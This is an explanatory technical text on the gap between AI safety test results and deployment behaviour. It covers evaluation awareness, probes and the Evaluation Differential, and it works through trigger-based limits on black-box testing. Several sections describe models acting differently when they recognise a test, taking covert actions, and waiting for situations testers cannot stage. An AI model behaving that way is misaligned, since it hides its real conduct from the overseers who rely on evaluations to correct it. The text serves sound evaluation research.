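A reweighted evaluation can give the wrong failure rate even with full overlap and perfect weights. Reweighting is based on the assumption of covariate shift, which means that the model behaves the same way on a given kind of input in testing and in deployment. The evaluator can't confirm this from the available data, because nobody has graded the deployment inputs.

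### The condition and a hidden cue

Let $z$ be the features that the classifier receives for an input. Let $g_{\text{eval}}(z)$ be the model's failure rate on evaluation inputs with those features, and $g_{\text{dep}}(z)$ its failure rate on deployment inputs with the same features. Reweighting is guaranteed to work only if

$$g_{\text{eval}}(z) = g_{\text{dep}}(z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ found in deployment}.$$

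If $R_{\text{rew}}$ is the estimate that perfect weights would give, the remaining error is

$$R_{\text{dep}} - R_{\text{rew}} = \sum_z p_{\text{dep}}(z)\,\bigl[g_{\text{dep}}(z) - g_{\text{eval}}(z)\bigr].$$

Collecting more deployment inputs or calibrating the classifier better does nothing to reduce this error.

Suppose a company builds a test from 1,000 messages that real users sent. The test software adds a line to each message asking for the answer in a fixed format. The model fails on 1% of messages with that line and 10% without it. The evaluator trains a domain classifier on the users' messages without the added line. Since the messages came from real traffic, the classifier has an AUC of 0.5, every weight is 1, and the estimated failure rate is 1%, while the true rate is 10%. With ten failures in 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and adding more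 items would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

If the features had included the added line, the classifier would have reached an AUC of 1 and every evaluation item would have had a weight of 0. The evaluator would then have known that reweighting the test was impossible. If the software had accidentally left the line off 50 of the 1,000 items, each of those 50 would have had a weight of 20. The estimate would then have been about 10%, with a standard error of 4 points.

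A hidden cue may be unrelated to testing. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

### The model as a domain classifier

The tested model can also act as a domain classifier, telling evaluation inputs from deployment inputs, and it often has more information than the evaluator's classifier. The model receives the standing instructions, the tool results, the file names and any dates in them, while the evaluator's classifier may receive only an embedding of the user's message. The model has also learned from its training data what published benchmarks look like.

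Researchers test whether a model can distinguish evaluation from deployment using *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and the probes also worked on real examples of both. The probes classified current deception tests as test-like, so those tests may already look artificial to the model.

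A model that carries information about whether it is being tested may still not mention it or act on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish between a model recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. It cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about testing to more refusals, and experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

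In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether six openly available models recognise a test and whether they say so. For each model, they built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated WildChat conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the benchmark gave no sign of awareness. The probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was correlated only weakly with whether the model remarked on testing, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that the rates of such remarks, which developers usually report in system cards, may be unreliable.

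However, WildChat conversations differ from benchmark questions in many ways, and a probe could separate them by format alone. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. The researchers then used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and one model, Gemma 2 9B, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, so its earlier success had come almost entirely from format.

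This makes it less likely that these models have a general concept of being tested. But that doesn't help an evaluator much, because a model that behaves differently on exam-style prompts breaks the condition whether or not it has such a concept. The models in this study were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's detector recognised nearly all traditional evaluations.

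### Which way the behaviour changes

*Evaluation awareness* threatens what social scientists call external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the evidence and lists the main remedies: making tests more like deployment, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing the awareness.

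The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The clearest evidence comes from experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, summarised by Vishwarupe and colleagues. Training a model against scheming reduced its covert actions but also made it more aware of its situation. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the model believing it was being tested.

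Other results show the opposite. For *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, researchers rewrote 371 role-playing test items to look more like real use while keeping the task the same. Across several leading models, deception fell and refusals rose. The average fall in deception is 12% in one version of the abstract and 25% in another, but both imply that the original test made the models look worse than they would in use. Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates tests from deployment. Pushing the model towards "deployment" lowered its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "evaluation" raised compliance by the same amount.

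One reason may be that models respond to what they think is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on potentially harmful requests. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test therefore can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low. The rate may also be about right, since Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in reward hacking when they made their audits more realistic.

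### What a test set alone can miss

Suppose a model fails on every input that contains a certain trigger and on no others. The trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs and one in ten deployment inputs. A random set of 1,000 test items will miss it with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of including it at least once, the evaluator would need about 30,000 items.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into a general limit on evaluators who can observe only a model's outputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the trigger's share of test inputs, $\delta$ its share of deployment inputs, $L$ the difference in failure rate between inputs with and without it, and $m$ the number of random test items. Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the deployment failure rate, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

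$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

In the example this is 2.3 percentage points, while a direct calculation gives nearly 5. If no test item contains the trigger, a safe model and an unsafe one produce identical test results, although their failure rates in use are 0% and 10%. The evaluator can do no better than estimate about 5%, which is off by about 5 points for either model.

The proof assumes that the two models behave identically on every input without the trigger, so there are no early signs of failure. It also assumes that the evaluator has no deployment inputs, which rules out using a domain classifier to compare them with the test set. In the example, 1,000 logged deployment inputs would include about 100 with the trigger. A good classifier with the right feature would give these weights of around 1,000, and the evaluator could then run the model on them and see it fail.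 The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on a test set alone, but a much weaker one against comparing the test set with real traffic. The second argument is strong again if the trigger never appears in the logs, for example because the trigger is a live payment system that the old model didn't have.

A second theorem covers evaluators who choose each question in light of earlier answers. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so no sequence of questions finds it faster than any other. The minimum error is $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, which is about 2 failures per 100,000 in the example. This is much smaller because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, no more common in deployment than in the test. An error of this size still matters to a safety team, since GPT-5.4's production rate for violent content was only 13.7 per 100,000.

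The third result uses a cryptographic trigger, which works like a password that the model can check but the evaluator can't produce in any feasible amount of time. The deployment environment holds a secret key and can put a valid password in every input. The proof relies on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption, and on the evaluator being unable to run the password check in either direction. A domain classifier would probably find nothing even if it received every character, because the passwords look random. But replaying a single logged deployment input would trigger the failure.

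Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that the limits don't imply ordinary training produces anything like them. The paper also proposes getting round the limits by using a probe on the model's internals to detect when the trigger is active. Its estimate of how common the trigger is in deployment correctly accounts for the probe's mistakes, but its formula for the failure rate on trigger inputs does not. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the trigger appears in 1% of inputs and the model always fails on those inputs, the formula gives a failure rate of about 9% instead of 100%.

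### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. They present the same task to a model in two kinds of context, one that resembles a test and one that resembles deployment. If $P_T$ and $P_D$ are the rates of some behaviour in the two, the *Evaluation Differential* is

$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D.$$

When the behaviour is a failure and the tasks are a representative sample of deployment, perfect reweighting still leaves an error the size of the differential. Subtracting the differential from the reweighted failure rate gives the failure rate in use, so a reweighted rate of 3% and a differential of −2 points mean a rate of 5% in use. The definition doesn't require the model to recognise anything, so it covers changes caused by question format as well as by scheming.

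The paper also proves that a single average score can't reveal the differential between a model's failure rates in test-like and deployment contexts. One model might fail in every test-like context and never in deployment, while another fails half the time in each. Over an equal mix of contexts, both models have a failure rate of 50%. An ordinary benchmark score contains even less information because all the benchmark's items come from test-like contexts.

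Their audit protocol is TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). The auditor first writes down the exact safety claim, including any threshold. Next, the auditor constructs the two kinds of context and checks whether people and a judge model can tell them apart, to list the cues that distinguish them. This check is similar to a domain classifier and has the same weakness, which is that the tested model might tell the contexts apart even when the raters can't. The auditor then gathers any other signs of test recognition, reruns the task in the deployment-like context, estimates the differential, and removes the cues one at a time to find which ones matter. The audit ends with a narrower version of the original claim.

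| Original claim | Finding | What the evaluator may still claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Any | It did X under the test conditions |
| The model does X in 5% of cases | Behaviour differs between contexts | It does X in 5% of test cases, with an upper or lower limit for deployment if the direction of the difference is known |
| The model does X in at most 10% of cases in use | The difference is large enough to break the limit | The limit holds in test-like contexts only |
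| Any claim about use | Nobody can construct a credible deployment context | Nothing about use yet, but the evaluator can say what evidence would settle it |

For the third row, Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a test that finds scheming in 5% of cases, which seems to support a limit of 10%. If other evidence suggested a differential of −20 points, a figure they invented for illustration, the rate in use would be 25%. In the OpenAI and Apollo case, they conclude that the training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, but that the published results can't establish a lasting reduction in use.

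The protocol is useful mainly because it requires evaluators to state which claim their evidence supports. So far its designers have applied it only to three published incidents, without new measurements. The result also depends heavily on who chooses the deployment-like context. If the developer alone chooses, the audit may confirm whatever the developer already wanted to say, so the protocol's designers recommend letting outside auditors contest the choice.

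### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

A more fundamental objection is that no test of a dangerous model can fully match its deployment. To test an untrusted model safely, developers have to limit the harm it can do, for example by giving it a fake bank account, but the model may need a real one to be useful in deployment. A sufficiently capable model disposed to misbehave could therefore check whether its actions would have real effects, and behave well unless it was sure they would. It could wait for a situation that no tester could have staged, so it wouldn't have to classify every situation correctly.

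The forum post *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift and points out that it also makes evaluation awareness hard to measure. Researchers can't observe how well a model recognises real deployment without deploying it, and they can't safely deploy it until they know that it isn't scheming. A domain classifier has the same difficulty and has to learn from a substitute, because before release there are no examples of the new model acting with its new powers.

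The post proposes using trusted people as that substitute. A team of human experts, helped by AI tools, would work in both a test environment and one with real powers, such as access to a computing cluster and the internet, and try to tell them apart. The researchers would then turn the tested model itself into a domain classifier by fine-tuning it on the recorded sessions with their true labels. This uses the model's ability to pick up subtle clues in text, and according to the post, a model of roughly expert human ability is unlikely to be able to resist such training. If neither the experts nor the classifier could separate the environments, a model of similar ability probably couldn't either.

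The authors acknowledge that a model might explore its environment better than the people did, because it detects clues they would miss. The classifier might also rely on a difference that the model couldn't use, such as a newer version of a software package in every deployment session. Keeping the test environments up to date would reduce that problem. The classifier might also learn only which kinds of evaluation the researchers built, so the authors recommend testing it on kinds that were absent from its training. They expect the method to be expensive, and they don't expect it to work for AI far beyond human ability.

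A commenter on the post objected that average distinguishability is the wrong target, because a model that needs to attack only once can wait for the most obviously real situation among, say, a billion deployments, and testers can't estimate from far fewer tests how real that situation will look. The calculation used for the trigger supports this. An evaluator would need about three billion random test items for a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-billion case, even if that case were safe to include.

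The post gives a partial answer in a footnote. Testers don't have to cover every kind of deployment as long as the model doesn't know which kinds they have covered. If they chose the kinds at random, a model that saw an opportunity to misbehave would always run some risk of being caught. This deters a model only in situations that testers could plausibly have staged, so it works better against stealing a file than against an action whose effects have already been reported in the news.

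### Ordinary failures and a paired test

Many of the failures that developers measure don't depend on a model waiting for the right moment to misbehave. A model that invents a reference probably does so because it doesn't know the answer, and it would do the same in a test. Williams and colleagues found that replaying real traffic predicted many such failures fairly accurately. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that a deployment-like context also seems to reduce evaluation awareness considerably.

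Experiments by Nayan and colleagues also give some support to this reply, although their own conclusion is more pessimistic. They gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. Compliance was only one percentage point lower with the "real" framing than with the "graded" one, and both framings may have made the models more careful. However, some models changed much more, and telling a model that a situation is real may not make it respond as it would in real use.

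Ordinary failures can still violate the condition. For example, the simulated environment caused most of the 21-fold error in forecasting calculator hacking. Evaluators therefore have reason to test the condition even when nobody suspects the model of scheming.

One way to do so is to run the same items in both contexts. The evaluator might take 1,000 requests from real traffic and put each to the model twice, once in the test software and once with the instructions, tools and formatting of the live product. The model version and sampling settings stay the same. A grader who doesn't know which context a reply came from marks both. Let $b$ be the number of items that fail only in the product context and $c$ the number that fail only in the test context. The estimated change in the failure rate is $(b-c)/n$, and McNemar's test checks whether it could be due to chance by comparing

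$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. In the hidden-cue example, the evaluator might find 8 items that fail in both contexts, 2 that fail only in the test and 92 that fail only in the product. The difference is 9 percentage points and the statistic is about 86, so the hidden cue would be obvious.

Detecting smaller differences requires many more pairs. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 1.5% and half of the failures in the test also occurred in the product, the evaluator would need about 4,700 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a failure as rare as violent content in GPT-5.4, detecting a doubling would require roughly 60,000 to 170,000 pairs, depending on how often the same requests fail in both contexts. The evaluator would usually need fewer pairs if they started with requests on which the model often fails, measured the change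 separately for each kind of request, and weighted the results by how common each kind is in deployment. A domain classifier could supply those weights.

The evaluator also needs to know how much results vary between identical runs, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Nayan and colleagues ran identical copies of 120 harmless prompts and found an average difference of 0.14 percentage points. That probably understates the variation for harmful requests, where a model may be close to the line between refusing and complying. Repeating some of the actual test items in the same context would be a better control. Results also depend on the grading method. Among 140 comparisons, Nayan and colleagues found one significant framing effect with a grader that searched for keywords and 21 with a language model as the grader.

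If the two contexts give different results, the evaluator can vary the differences one at a time, for example by keeping the product's tools but restoring the exam-style format. Reporting the direction of the change for each kind of request also helps, since an increase for one kind can offset a decrease for another and leave the overall rate unchanged.

Before release, the product context in such a test is still simulated. A model that recognises both versions as tests may behave well in both, in which case the measured difference will be zero. After release, the evaluator can use real replies for the product side and replay the same conversations in the test software. This compares the test with actual deployment on requests that users have made. The result comes too late to inform that model's release, and it applies to the next model only if that model responds to the same cues in the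 same way.
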